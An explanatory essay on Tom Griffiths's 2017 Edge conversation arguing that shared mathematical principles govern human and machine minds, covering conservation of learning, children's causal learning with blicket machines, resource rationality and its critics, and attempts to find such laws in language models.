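# Tom Griffiths's "Aerodynamics for Cognition": shared principles of human and machine intelligence

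## What did Tom Griffiths argue in 2017?

*Aerodynamics For Cognition* (2017) is a conversation with the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths, published on 21 August 2017 by Edge, a website for talks and essays by scientists. Griffiths argued that the same mathematical principles apply to human and machine minds, just as aerodynamics applies to both birds and jets, and that we can find those principles by studying people. He also argued that an organism or machine with finite resources is rational when it uses the best method those resources allow. Edge printed no replies. Responses appeared elsewhere and mostly address Griffiths's ideas rather than the conversation itself.

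Griffiths studied psychology in Perth, Australia, and did his doctorate at Stanford with the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum. In 2017 he directed the Computational Cognitive Science Lab at the University of California, Berkeley. He now runs the lab at Princeton and also directs the university's Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence, according to Brain Inspired's *BI 233 Tom Griffiths*, a podcast episode about his book *The Laws of Thought*.

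Researchers in Griffiths's field build computational models of cognition, descriptions of mental abilities precise enough to run on a computer. Griffiths starts with a problem people have to solve, such as working out what causes what, and restates it mathematically. He then takes a good solution from statistics or machine learning, treats it as a hypothesis about how people think, and tests its predictions in experiments.

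Much of this work concerns inductive bias, meaning anything other than the data that influences what a learner concludes. Learners need such bias because the data rarely determine a single conclusion. For example, many grammars could have produced the limited number of sentences a child hears. Griffiths's own example is that people who hear that A causes B expect A to make B almost certain. A standard statistical test assumes much less. It looks for any dependence between the two variables, so it needs many observations, while a person needs only a few.

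The expected utility of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If a bet wins 10 dollars half the time and loses 4 dollars the other half, and every dollar matters equally to the bettor, its expected utility is 5 minus 2, or 3. Economists have traditionally considered the rational choice to be the action with the highest expected utility, however much calculation it takes to find it.

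### The flight argument

Edge took the title "Aerodynamics for Cognition" from a passage near the end of the talk, after Griffiths had discussed causal learning, children, apps that reward people with points, and the behavioural data that technology companies hold. In that passage, Griffiths answers a familiar objection from critics, who say that engineers did not arrive at jet aircraft by copying birds, so AI researchers have no particular reason to study human minds.

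Griffiths did not contest the history, but he pointed out that birds and jets both have to stay in the air, and that the physics of air limits every way of doing so. A bird's wing is one solution that works, so studying its shape can teach us about aerodynamics, and those lessons apply equally to jets. He then made the same argument about the human mind. It is the best available example of an intelligent system, and it copes with problems that have traditionally been hard for computers, such as learning from very little data. If the structure of those problems limits any solver, studying how people solve them may reveal limits that apply to machines too.

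This is a reason to look for such laws, but it does not establish that they exist. Griffiths described his own research as an attempt to identify them.

The neuroscientist David Marr had already made this comparison in *Vision* (1982). He wrote that nobody can understand flight by studying only feathers, because feathers make sense only in light of aerodynamics. Marr wanted to separate the problem a system solves from the procedure it uses and from the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

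In a 2016 interview for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, Griffiths had said where he expected to find the shared principles. Finan Adamson introduced the interview in *Tom Griffiths on Cognitive Science and AI* (2016). The group's notes, *Conversation with Tom Griffiths*, list three candidates: neurons as units of computation, the efficiency of particular mental strategies, and the structure of the problem itself. Griffiths thought abstract problems and their ideal solutions were the most likely place to find an equivalent of aerodynamics.

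That choice makes the claim easier to defend. If the principles belong to the problem, they apply even to a machine with no neurons, and people and machines can still solve the problem in quite different ways. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), with Griffiths as a co-author, use the same analogy for programs that learn to predict the next word of a text. They note that some birds flap and others soar, but all obey the same aerodynamics.

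### Conservation of learning

The clearest principle of this kind in the conversation is what Griffiths called the "conservation of learning", the idea that a learner can be good at learning only certain kinds of things. A bias towards one answer is also a bias against others, so it speeds up learning when that answer is right and slows it down when another is.

Schaffer (1994) proved a similar theorem in machine learning. *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* shows that good performance in some learning situations must come with equally bad performance in others. For example, suppose two blocks remain untested, and each may or may not start a machine, which makes four possible worlds. A learner who guesses that both blocks work is right twice in one world, once in two worlds and never in the fourth, so the average across the four worlds is one correct guess out of two. A learner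 who guesses that neither works has the same average, as does one who tosses a coin. The arithmetic applies to both people and computers, as a counterpart of aerodynamics would have to.

The law's weak point is that it averages over every conceivable world equally. *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, a reply to Schaffer, accepts the law as true but finds it relevant only in a uniformly random universe, which ours is not. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) presents evidence that real data tend to be simple, meaning that a short program can reproduce them, and that neural networks also favour simple data. A general preference for simplicity may therefore be very little disadvantage to a learner in practice. This does not undermine Griffiths's version, because he was talking about more specific expectations, which help in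 common situations and hinder in rare ones.

### Children, adults and the blicket machine

His example was a box that lights up and plays music when an experimenter puts the right blocks, which psychologists call "blickets", on it. Adults normally assume that each blicket can start the machine alone (the disjunctive rule). The machine can also need two blickets together (the less usual conjunctive rule). Griffiths told Edge that children work out the conjunctive rule faster than adults do.

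Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues, including Griffiths and the Berkeley psychologist Alison Gopnik, published the evidence in *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults* (*Cognition*, May 2014). In the first experiment, 32 four-year-olds and 143 undergraduates watched demonstrations that fitted either the single-block rule or the combination rule. Everyone then saw the same ambiguous demonstrations with new blocks. Block D failed three times alone, block E failed once alone, and D together with block F started the machine twice. Under the single-block rule, F starts the machine and D has no effect. Under the combination rule, D is probably a blicket as well, so people's judgments of D show which rule they have carried over. After training on the combination rule, children called D a blicket about 66 percent of the time and adults about 24 percent. After training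 on the single-block rule, the two groups did not differ significantly.

The adults may only have been stricter about the word "blicket", so the researchers asked another 74 children, mostly four or five years old, and 82 adults which blocks they would use to turn the machine on. After the combination training, 21 of 25 children chose several blocks, while 18 of 28 adults chose one. No child chose several after the single-block training. A third experiment used flowers that make a toy bear sneeze instead of the machine, in case adults have special expectations about gadgets. None of the 27 students picked out the flower that mattered only in combination.

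Griffiths's claims to Edge go somewhat beyond these results. The experimenters gave children and adults the same demonstrations and recorded what they concluded, but did not measure speed. Griffiths also said that children have not acquired the adult bias. However, *When Younger Learners Can Be Better* (Gopnik, Griffiths and Lucas, 2015) reported that both groups favoured the single-block rule when they saw only the ambiguous demonstrations. Children seem to start with the same expectation as adults and give it up more easily.

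Lucas and colleagues tried to measure how firmly each group believed that one blicket is enough to start the machine. They used a Bayesian model, in which a learner combines how plausible a hypothesis was beforehand with how well it predicts the data. The model gives the probability that *n* blickets start the machine as 1 / (1 + e^(−*g*(*n* − *b*))), where *b* is roughly the number of blickets the machine needs and *g* is its reliability. Adults' answers fitted prior beliefs about *b* with a mean of 0.2 and a variance of only 0.05, which is near-certainty that one blicket is enough. Children's answers fitted a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 1.9, which leaves a two-blicket machine quite possible. A firmer prior belief takes stronger evidence to overturn. For example, someone who starts at, say, 20 to 1 in favour of the one-blicket rule needs evidence 20 times likelier under the other rule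 to reach even odds, while someone who starts at 2 to 1 needs evidence only twice as likely.

Gopnik (2020), in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, reports that her group found the same age difference in low-income families in Peru and among children in Head Start, an American preschool programme for poor families. But the adults in the 2014 experiments could only watch. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, let 102 adults run their own tests on a similar machine with four objects, and had another 102 watch those same tests and their results. Under the combination rule, 69 percent of the experimenters identified exactly the right objects, against 45 percent of the watchers. Both groups saw the same evidence, so some of the adults' difficulty comes from having to learn by watching. Samiei and colleagues tested no children, so their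 study doesn't show whether children would still do better than adults if both could experiment.

They tested six language models, which newer ones have since overtaken. OpenAI's GPT-5 found both the rule and the objects in all 24 trials with the single-block rule and in 22 of 24 with the combination rule. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini did so in 18 and 6. All six models did worse on the combination rule, and so did people. This fits a 2025 finding, described in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), that language-model agents share the adult preference for single causes. But the lower scores are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because a single success with two blocks leaves several possible explanations, so even a learner with no preference needs more tests to identify the combination rule.

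### Childhood as exploration

Griffiths connected children's openness to a problem that machine-learning researchers call the explore–exploit trade-off. Someone new to a city can try an unknown restaurant or go back to a good one. Early on, it makes sense to try new places, because a better one probably exists and there are many dinners left to enjoy it. Later, returning to a favorite makes more sense, because finding a better place is less likely and fewer dinners remain. Griffiths endorsed Gopnik's hypothesis that human life follows the same pattern, with exploration in childhood and exploitation later. On this view, even a toddler's habit of putting everything in the mouth is a reasonable way to learn what the world contains.

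One experiment in Gopnik's review shows a benefit of exploring. Players placed blocks on a machine that gave rewards for some and charged for others, and only a combination of features, such as black with stripes, identified the costly ones. After one loss, adults tended to avoid every black block, so they never saw the evidence that would have corrected them. Preschoolers kept trying all the blocks and learned the rule. Gopnik also notes that adults do better than children on almost all laboratory tasks, so these results are exceptions, found mostly where the right answer is unusual.

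The mechanism remains unsettled. Children may hold weaker prior beliefs, or they may search more boldly, taking up unlikely hypotheses often at first and less often with age, much like the computer search method called simulated annealing. A bold searcher also gives each observation less weight, but Lucas and colleagues could not separate the two accounts because both predict nearly the same answers in the blicket task.

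### Finite resources, and what he did not claim

Griffiths's other main argument was that the rationality of a person or machine should be judged by whether it uses the best algorithm available to it, given both its limits and the errors it will make. The classic standard requires the right answer, regardless of how much computation it takes. By Griffiths's standard, some well-known human mistakes, such as overestimating the risk of a plane crash, can result from a sensible use of limited thinking. He credited the name "bounded optimality" to his Berkeley colleague Stuart Russell, a computer scientist. The term "resource rationality", which later readers often attach to the conversation, appears in his next Edge talk, *Humans* (2019), but not in this one.

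Both arguments led Griffiths to AI safety. To help people, a machine must infer from their behaviour what they want, which requires a realistic model of how people with limited minds turn wishes into actions. In 2017 he thought machines were still much worse than people at this kind of reasoning.

When Griffiths said he was "not particularly worried", he was referring to the psychological challenges of living with intelligent machines, and he did not argue that advanced AI would be safe. His reason was that people already live among other people, whose minds they cannot see into. He then said that the motives of machines more intelligent than people would be hard to reason about. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, already made moves that looked opaque because they were meant to slightly improve its chance of winning many steps later. In 2016 he had suggested to AI Impacts that safety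 researchers might learn something from how societies produce "human-compatible humans", but said this would certainly not supply all the answers, since many of the concerns are about superhuman intelligence and machines that can modify themselves.

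## What does it mean to reason well with limited computing power?

The standard of rationality that Griffiths endorsed comes from Stuart Russell. In *Defining Intelligence*, an Edge talk from February of that year, Russell (2017) explained that AI researchers cannot simply adopt the economists' standard of choosing the action with the highest expected utility. No machine can calculate that action even in chess, which is tiny and simple compared with the real world.

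Russell wanted a standard that some program is certain to meet. A real machine has finite speed and memory, so it can run only a finite number of programs. In a given kind of environment, at least one of those programs does at least as well on average as any other. Russell calls such a program bounded-optimal. Suppose a chess computer has one minute per move. One program might look three moves ahead along every line of play, while another looks ten moves ahead but follows only the promising lines. Neither plays perfectly. If the second wins more often than any other program the computer could run, it is bounded-optimal, even though it loses some games.

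This standard applies to whole programs rather than single actions. Russell argues that the question of what you should do when you cannot calculate what you should do has no answer. But we can ask which program does best on average across the decisions it will face. The best program depends on the machine, so it may be different on a faster computer.

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon had written about limited reasoners since the 1950s. He argued that people often do well to "satisfice", or take the first option that is good enough. But his idea of bounded rationality did not specify a best strategy, and Griffiths said in his 2019 Edge talk that Simon had left the idea vague on purpose, to make people think about alternatives. In Griffiths's description, bounded rationality rules out the perfect strategy and leaves many others, while bounded optimality means using the best of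 those. Satisficing may be the best one, especially when information is hard to get.

In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) apply bounded optimality to people and call it resource rationality. They extend Griffiths's usual method with assumptions about which mental operations are available and how much computation each requires, then work out the best strategy within those limits.

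### When is more thinking worthwhile?

A reasoner with limited computing power has to decide what to think about and when to stop. Russell's answer, called rational metareasoning, is to do the computations expected to improve the final decision most quickly. A chess player, for instance, gains little from planning how to win after a blunder that the opponent is unlikely to make.

Suppose you can have either 5 dollars or an envelope that is equally likely to hold 0 or 12 dollars. Without more information, you should take the envelope, which is worth 6 dollars on average. If you could work out what was inside, you would take the 12 dollars half the time and the 5 dollars otherwise, for an average of 8.50 dollars. Working it out is worth up to 2.50 dollars of your time and effort. If the sure payment were 13 dollars, working out what was inside would be worth nothing, because it could not change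 your choice.

Lieder and Griffiths's rule for a single decision, slightly simplified, is:

best *h* = argmax over *h* in *H* of { E[*u*(result)] − E[cost(*t*, *ρ*, *λ*)] }

Here *h* is a heuristic, and *H* is the set of heuristics that a particular brain can carry out. *u*(result) is the utility of the resulting judgment or decision. The cost depends on how long the heuristic takes (*t*), the mental resources it uses (*ρ*), and what those resources would be worth elsewhere per unit of time (*λ*). E is the average over possible outcomes, given the environment and what the person sees and believes at the start. "Argmax" gives the heuristic with the largest average utility minus cost.

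How long someone thinks matters because time spent on one decision is not available for the next. Lieder and Griffiths describe a 2014 analysis by Vul and colleagues of how many possible outcomes someone should imagine before acting. If acting takes no more than three times as long as imagining one outcome, imagining just one per decision earns the most over time, though higher stakes justify imagining more.

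### Imagining a game of Russian roulette

Which outcomes should you imagine, if you have time for only a few? Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, studied this with Russian roulette, in which a revolver has one bullet in six chambers. Someone who imagines outcomes as often as they really happen will imagine surviving five times out of six. The chance that *n* imagined games all miss the bullet is (5/6)^*n*, which is still 40 percent after five games. It takes 38 imagined games to be 99.9 percent sure of seeing the bullet at least once, and 51 to be 99.99 percent sure. (Griffiths told Edge that 51 gives 99.9 percent, but the paper has the correct figure.)

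The solution is to imagine each outcome in proportion to its probability times the absolute value of its utility. If survival is worth +1, for the thrill, and death is worth −1000, the products are 5/6 × 1, or about 0.8, for survival and 1/6 × 1000, or about 167, for death. Death therefore comes to mind 99.5 percent of the time. The paper uses minus one billion for death, which makes the effect even stronger.

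This exaggerates the danger, but we can correct for it by multiplying each imagined utility by the outcome's true probability divided by the probability of imagining it. Death then counts as −167.5 and survival as +167.5. On average, the estimate is −166, which is the game's expected utility, so it has no bias. It is also much more reliable, since the standard deviation of an estimate from one imagined game falls from about 373 to about 24.

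The bias arises because Lieder and colleagues use only relative weights, which they divide by their total. The exact correction requires summing probability times utility size over every possible outcome, which in real life is about as hard as calculating the expected utility itself. With a single imagined outcome, the weight cancels out and the estimate is that outcome's utility. This is usually −1000, which is six times too pessimistic. The person still makes the right decision, after imagining one game instead of dozens. The bias shrinks quickly as the number of imagined outcomes grows.

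Weighting outcomes by utility has a larger advantage for rarer disasters. Suppose riding without a helmet carries a one-in-a-million chance of an outcome with a utility of minus one billion. Someone who imagines outcomes at their true rates must imagine almost 700,000 to have an even chance of considering the disaster, while someone who weights them by utility will almost always think of it first.

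People could do this without arithmetic if extreme experiences left stronger memories and therefore came to mind more often. The physicist Seth Lloyd objected at Edge that no shark had ever attacked him, so he would put the risk at zero based on his own past. Griffiths replied that the samples can also come from what people have read and heard from others.

### Do people over-represent extreme events?

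Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people online to estimate how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, and to rate how extreme each event was. They excluded 22 people who failed attention checks. The more extreme the event, the more participants tended to overestimate its frequency (the rank correlation across 37 events was 0.46). Participants overestimated suicide by 927 percent and divorce by 27 percent, and underestimated moving home by 52 percent.

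But the extreme events were also mostly rare, and people tend to overestimate how often rare events happen. The researchers therefore turned to a 2014 experiment by Christopher Madan and colleagues in which the outcomes were equally common. Players repeatedly chose between doors. One door gave 40 points or nothing with equal probability, and another took away 40 points or nothing. Afterwards, most players thought of the 40-point outcome first. They also overestimated how often the 40-point loss had happened, but not the 40-point gain. This is better evidence that extremity itself leads people to overestimate an event's frequency, at least for losses.

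The theory also has to predict people's choices, and Griffiths told Edge that the sampling method does this better than prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's influential description of how people choose between risks. In a set of 60 choices between gambles, the method's mean squared error (the average squared gap between the predicted and actual share of people taking the risk) was 0.027, compared with 0.084 for the standard version of prospect theory. However, prospect theory correctly predicted which option people would prefer in 93 percent of cases, compared with 87 percent for the sampling method. A version of prospect theory with some randomness added also had a lower error than the sampling method, at 0.012.

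Lieder and colleagues reply that they derived their model from a general principle, while competing models were mostly designed to fit known results. This is an advantage, but their model only narrowly reproduces some of those results. In the Allais paradox, most people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble with a 33 percent chance of $2,500, a 66 percent chance of $2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. When the experimenter removes a 66 percent chance of $2,400 from both options, most people switch to the gamble. The model also predicts a switch, but it predicts that people will then choose the gamble only 50.4 percent of the time.

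*Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports an experiment that separated the two effects in choices based on experience. People gave extra weight to extreme outcomes, but they also acted as if rare outcomes were less common than they were, and the second effect was considerably larger. So when people rely on their own experience, they may still give too little weight to rare disasters, the case the roulette argument is meant to explain.

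### Points for short-sighted planners

If people already use good strategies for their limited minds, teaching them ideal rationality may not help much. Griffiths suggested changing their surroundings instead. Suppose writing a report takes five evenings, the effort of each evening counts as −5 points, and finishing earns 100 points. An evening of television is worth 2 points. Someone who looks only one evening ahead compares −5 with 2 and watches television. If a computer instead awards 20 of the 100 points each evening, the same person compares 15 with 2 and finishes the report.

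*Cognitive Prostheses for Goal Achievement* (Lieder, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea in four experiments, each more realistic than the last. According to Scientific American, a system gave each task points chosen to encourage that particular person to finish all their tasks. With the points, people made better decisions faster, procrastinated less and wasted less time on unimportant tasks. This makes the theory useful in practice, but it does not show that people's own planning is resource-rational, because the points can help anyone who plans less far ahead than the task requires.

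A short-sighted planner can also benefit from optimism. Griffiths described someone planning a twenty-year career who can see only five years ahead. With accurate expectations, that person would pass up an opportunity that is unlikely to work out and whose main rewards come after year five. An optimist would try for it and often fail, but would be in a position to get the later rewards if it worked out.

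### Ripcords, selfies and beliefs that move the wrong way

The journal that published Lieder and Griffiths's article also printed responses from other researchers. The harshest came from the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus, who pointed out that parachutists have forgotten to pull their ripcords and that hundreds of people have died taking selfies. Mistakes with such terrible consequences are hard to see as a sensible way to save effort. Memory tricks also let ordinary people remember far more than usual, which suggests that the brain's hardware does not fix our normal limits.

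Davis and Marcus also argued that the theory could become empty. Everything a brain does is within the limits of its structure, so a researcher who can keep adding limits can call any behavior optimal.

Lieder and Griffiths replied that they assume optimality to find hypotheses, not to prove people rational. They added that the standard concerns average performance over all the situations a person might face, so a memory system could be the best available overall and still fail a parachutist. Deciding how long to think also takes thought, so even a resource-rational person will sometimes be too impulsive and sometimes think too long.

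The point about averages is correct, so a few dramatic mistakes cannot refute the theory. But averaging also makes the theory harder to test, because the result depends on which situations we include. Lieder and Griffiths suggested that human memory may suit the problems of our evolutionary past, such as finding our way and dealing with other people. If researchers choose that environment only after seeing where memory fails, Davis and Marcus's objection that the theory is empty still holds.

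The reply also makes the theory sound more modest than the original article did. In that article, Lieder and Griffiths proposed that psychologists redefine a cognitive bias as a departure from resource rationality, which makes resource rationality a standard for judging people. Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, accepted the method but found the case for that standard unconvincing.

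Eric Mandelbaum and colleagues raised a different problem. In a 1975 experiment, Christians read a fake news report that newly discovered letters showed the Bible to be fraudulent. Those who believed the report came to believe more strongly that Jesus was the Son of God. A shortage of time or memory might explain why people respond too little to evidence, but not why their beliefs move in the opposite direction. Lieder and Griffiths pointed to existing models in which this response can be rational. But Mandelbaum and colleagues had already noted that such models typically assume people distrust the source, whereas these readers believed the report, so this case shouldn't be treated as explained.

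### Finding the strategy and measuring the limits

Finding the best strategy can be harder than solving the original problem, because it means comparing many strategies across many situations. A person who tried to do this before every decision would never decide anything. Lieder and Griffiths answer that people don't need to, because evolution, childhood development and learning have already found good strategies for most of our decisions. The neuroscientist Wei Ji Ma and the economist Michael Woodford objected that this does not explain how those strategies are found. Learners have limited experience of the world, so they may never find the best strategy. Lieder and Griffiths accept that people may need heuristics for choosing heuristics.

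Researchers can sometimes solve the problem on a computer by treating each step of thinking as a move in a game and searching for the best sequence of moves. One such search found a strategy that psychologists had not described, for choosing between several bets whose payoffs are hidden until the player clicks on them. When the stakes are low and one outcome is much more likely than the others, the best strategy is to check only the payoffs for that outcome and take the first bet that pays enough. In a follow-up experiment, people used this strategy in just those situations. This is some of the best evidence for the method, because the theory predicted the behavior before anyone had looked for it.

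People still fall short of the optimum. In a study of planning that Lieder and Griffiths describe, people achieved about 86 percent of the best possible trade-off between good decisions and time, but only about 55 percent of their steps matched the best strategy. Prystawski, Mohnert and colleagues found in *Resource-Rational Models of Human Goal Pursuit* (2021) that people pursue goals in a changing environment much less efficiently than an optimal planner would.

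All these comparisons depend on getting the limits right. Ma and Woodford pointed out that some models penalize the amount of information a person stores, while others penalize neural activity. Some set a fixed maximum, while others let people use more, with a penalty that grows as they do. These choices lead to different predictions, and researchers have no principled way to decide between them. Lieder and Griffiths agreed that this is a central problem. They recommend measuring people's limits separately and testing each model on behavior it was not built to explain, but they admit that researchers often have to estimate the limits from the behavior itself.

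*The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Lieder, Callaway and Griffiths, 2026), a book-length account of the theory, still presents it both as a new way to understand irrational behavior and as a way to model the mind. The evidence better supports the second use, which *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) defends by comparing it to the study of gravity after Newton. Astronomers calculated how the planets should move, then used the differences from the observed orbits to discover what they had left out. Psychologists can similarly compare people's behavior with an optimal model of thinking, and each mismatch may reveal a limit they did not know about. On this view, the model is useful even when people fail to match it, provided that researchers then find independent evidence for the limit they propose.

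## If the principles are shared, why do human and machine minds differ?

People and machines can follow the same principles and still think differently if they work under different limits, as Griffiths argued in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020). A person has one lifetime to learn in and one brain to think with, and can't copy that brain's contents into another. Engineers can give a machine many lifetimes of data, add processors when a problem is hard, and copy what one machine has learned to another. Griffiths therefore expects machines to have a different kind of intelligence from ours, even when they do a task better than we do.

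### Three human limits

People have limited time, so they have to learn quickly. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognize a tiger would have been killed before learning to, and even a whole lifetime is less than a million hours. OpenAI trained its 2020 language model, GPT-3, on more than 400 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 150 words a minute, a person would have to talk nonstop for more than 5,000 years to say that much. In February 2026, Griffiths said on physicist Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape that a child learns language in about five years, while language models need the equivalent of 5,000 to 50,000 years of continuous speech. The real gap is larger, because no child hears speech continuously.

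Griffiths attributes the difference to inductive bias. Evolution supplied some of that bias, but children also see the things people talk about and use words to get what they want, advantages that a model trained only on text lacks.

His lab tries to reproduce such biases with a method called meta-learning, which has two loops. In the inner loop, a neural network learns one language from a small amount of data. The outer loop adjusts the network's starting weights, the numbers that determine how it responds before any learning, so that it learns many different languages well. One popular version chooses the starting weights *θ* that minimize

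Σ *L*ₜ(*θ* − *α*∇*L*ₜ(*θ*))

where *L*ₜ is the network's error on task *t*, ∇*L*ₜ is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and *α* is the size of one learning step. The sum therefore measures how well the network does after a step of learning on each task. Griffiths compares the outer loop to evolution and the inner loop to an individual's learning.

Limited computation leads people to set subgoals. Suppose a goal is six steps away and each step offers ten choices, which makes a million possible routes. If you first aim for a landmark halfway, you check a thousand routes to the landmark and another thousand from there to the goal. That is 2,000 checks instead of a million, though you may miss the best route because it may not pass through the landmark. With enough computation you could plan the whole route at once, so Griffiths considers subgoals a result of limited computation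 and not a necessary part of intelligence.

The Rubik's cube shows the same tradeoff. Mathematicians have used a lot of computation to prove that 20 moves are enough to solve the cube from any position. But the shortest solutions have little structure that a person could learn, and Griffiths likens them to entries in a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human methods take about 50 moves, but they have subgoals, such as finishing one side first. Each method requires memorizing a few dozen to a few hundred sequences of moves and fits in a short booklet.

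People cannot copy knowledge directly from one brain to another, so they rely on language and teaching. Writing, science and companies let them combine what many people have learned. Griffiths describes how a society could carry out Bayesian reasoning that no member does alone. For example, 50 people might believe theory A and 50 theory B when something happens that is twice as likely under A as under B. If the next generation chooses teachers in proportion to how well their theories predicted the event, about 67 of 100 learners will adopt A and 33 will adopt B, which matches the two-to-one odds given by Bayes' rule.

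Griffiths acknowledges that other animals share all three limits. The limits may explain why language and teaching are useful, but they cannot explain why humans developed science and other animals did not. They better explain how people differ from machines. This explanation could be tested, because a machine with human limits should come to resemble us. Griffiths's example of such a machine is a space probe with little power and a slow connection to Earth.

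### What would count as a law?

A counterpart of aerodynamics should apply to any mind and make predictions that an experiment could contradict. On the Mindscape podcast, Griffiths suggested Bayes' rule as a candidate, but said that researchers have not codified the laws of thought as physicists have codified thermodynamics. He expects Bayesian inference to describe well how people, machines and even aliens draw conclusions from incomplete evidence. But Bayes' rule describes how a mind should change its beliefs, and people often depart from it, which a bird cannot do with the laws of aerodynamics.

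In 1987, the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a law that is easier to test. Under his universal law of generalization, our willingness to extend a property from one thing to another falls exponentially with the psychological distance between them, roughly as e^(−*kd*), where *d* is the distance and *k* determines how quickly it falls. Researchers usually find the distances by asking people how similar things are and then mapping similar things close together.

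Shepard derived the law from a problem any learner faces. Suppose a berry makes you ill, and you want to know which similar berries to avoid. The range of poisonous berries might be 1, 2 or 4 units wide on your map, all equally likely, and the berry you ate could be anywhere within it. A berry one unit away then has about a 42 percent chance of being poisonous. At two units the chance is 17 percent, and at three it is 8 percent. The curve falls steeply and then flattens, much like an exponential. Shepard found similar curves under many different assumptions about the possible ranges.

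In *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023), Marjieh, Jacoby, Griffiths and colleagues tested the law on photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables. They analyzed 214,200 existing similarity judgments and collected 390,819 generalization judgments from 2,406 people. These participants were told that the animal in one picture had a made-up enzyme and rated how likely the animal in another picture was to have it too. An exponential curve fitted the data very well, with an average correlation of 0.96 after correction for noise in the ratings.

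The exact shape of the curve is less certain. In Marjieh and colleagues' data, a quadratic curve largely overlapped the exponential one. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025), which examined how people describe abstract shapes to each other, found that a quadratic fitted slightly better than an exponential, and that both fitted much better than a straight line.

Researchers also disagree about why the curve is exponential. In *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, Chater and Vitányi replace distance on a psychological map with the length of the computer programs needed to turn one item into the other, which would extend the law to things that are hard to place on a map. Frank (2018) argues in *The Price equation program* that adding the same amount to every distance on a reasonable perceptual scale should not change the pattern. An exponential curve keeps its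 pattern because the addition multiplies every value by the same factor. If Frank is right, the law has more to do with measurement than with thought. But none of these derivations depends on neurons, so the law should apply to machines too.

### Looking for the laws in language models

In *Similarity All The Way Up*, Rakshit, Goldberg and Conklin (2026) built on Shepard's work. They gave 12 older language models text in 38 Indo-European languages and measured how similarly each model represented the languages. The resulting family trees largely matched one that other researchers had built from shared vocabulary, although several models paired Greek with Welsh. Among the eight models they compared on performance, those with more accurate trees tended to be better at applying a skill learned in one language to another. This supports a link between similarity and generalization, but eight models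 are a small sample. They also did not test whether generalization falls exponentially.

A machine may also judge similarity differently from a person. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) presents evidence that similar wording is a better predictor of how language models generalize than similar meaning. For example, many older models treated "good" and "bad" as close because the two words appear in similar sentences. Shepard's law describes how generalization falls with distance but doesn't specify which things are close, so people and machines could both follow it while judging similarity differently.

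Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, tested whether a much older law of perception applies to language models. Under Weber's law, the smallest difference we can notice between two quantities is proportional to their size, so telling 100 from 120 is about as hard as telling 10 from 12. One explanation is that small quantities are more common, so an efficient brain represents them more precisely. Small numbers are also more common in the text that language models learn from. In the two main models, the internal distances between numbers, durations and lengths fitted a logarithmic scale better than a linear one in every layer where Cacioli compared the two scales. The statistics of the data may therefore be enough to produce this pattern without a brain's energy limits.

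The models' behavior was less human. One model could compare numbers that differed by about 20 percent, which is within the human range, but the other did not show a comparable threshold. Both performed at chance when comparing durations and lengths. Changing the layers where the logarithmic pattern was strongest had little effect on the answers, so the models had a human-like scale but did not always use it. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar mismatch. Capable models often combined evidence in line with Bayes' rule, but some highly accurate ones did not use robust strategies.

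The result most like aerodynamics comes from Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025), in *Bound by semanticity*. They studied a conflict between seeing what things have in common and telling them apart. Suppose a system treats a fraction *b* of all possible items as similar to any given item, and cannot compare the rest. In the simplest case, its chances of success with two items are:

- choosing which of them is closer to a third: 1/2 + *b* − *b*²
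- recognizing which of them it is seeing again: 1 − *b*/2

When *b* is close to zero, the system recognizes items perfectly but can only guess which are alike. When *b* is one half, it succeeds 75 percent of the time at both tasks. A small neural network closely followed such curves as it learned, and Nurisso and colleagues report the same limits in larger models that process images and text. The law applies because real systems measure similarity with limited precision. Perfect precision would remove the conflict between the two tasks.

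### The case for scale

Shared principles do not guarantee that engineers will learn much from studying people. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that AI researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, made quick gains and then stalled, and that general methods able to use more computation eventually did better. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

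Griffiths largely accepts this history. In an early 2026 interview, SuperDataScience's *The Laws of Thought*, he said that scaling is much easier than engineering inductive bias, and that watching more birds will not help engineers build faster jet engines. But he suspects that the lesson may soon "come back and bite us", because machines still need far more data than children do.

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that such comparisons are little help in predicting how soon powerful AI will arrive. Suppose a simple neural network ten times the size of a brain would be enough for powerful AI. Evolution would still have produced a small, efficient and complicated brain, because a larger one needs more energy and makes birth harder. Evolution also couldn't easily have given children ten times as much experience, because a longer childhood gives predators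 more time to kill them. We would therefore expect the brain to be efficient whether powerful AI is easy or hard to build, so the brain's efficiency is almost no evidence either way.

Kokotajlo's historical evidence is that the power of engines relative to their weight rose for decades, and powered flight arrived at about the time they matched bird muscle. People still did not understand how birds soar. He calls this only weak evidence about AI, and it is a single case.

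He also says that a better objection would have to show that powerful AI requires some property of the brain and that engineers will not soon reproduce it. Learning from little data might qualify, because a machine cannot learn to manage a company by bankrupting thousands of them. Kokotajlo was not convinced, and he suspected that someone in 1895 could have made an equally plausible argument about the energy efficiency of birds.

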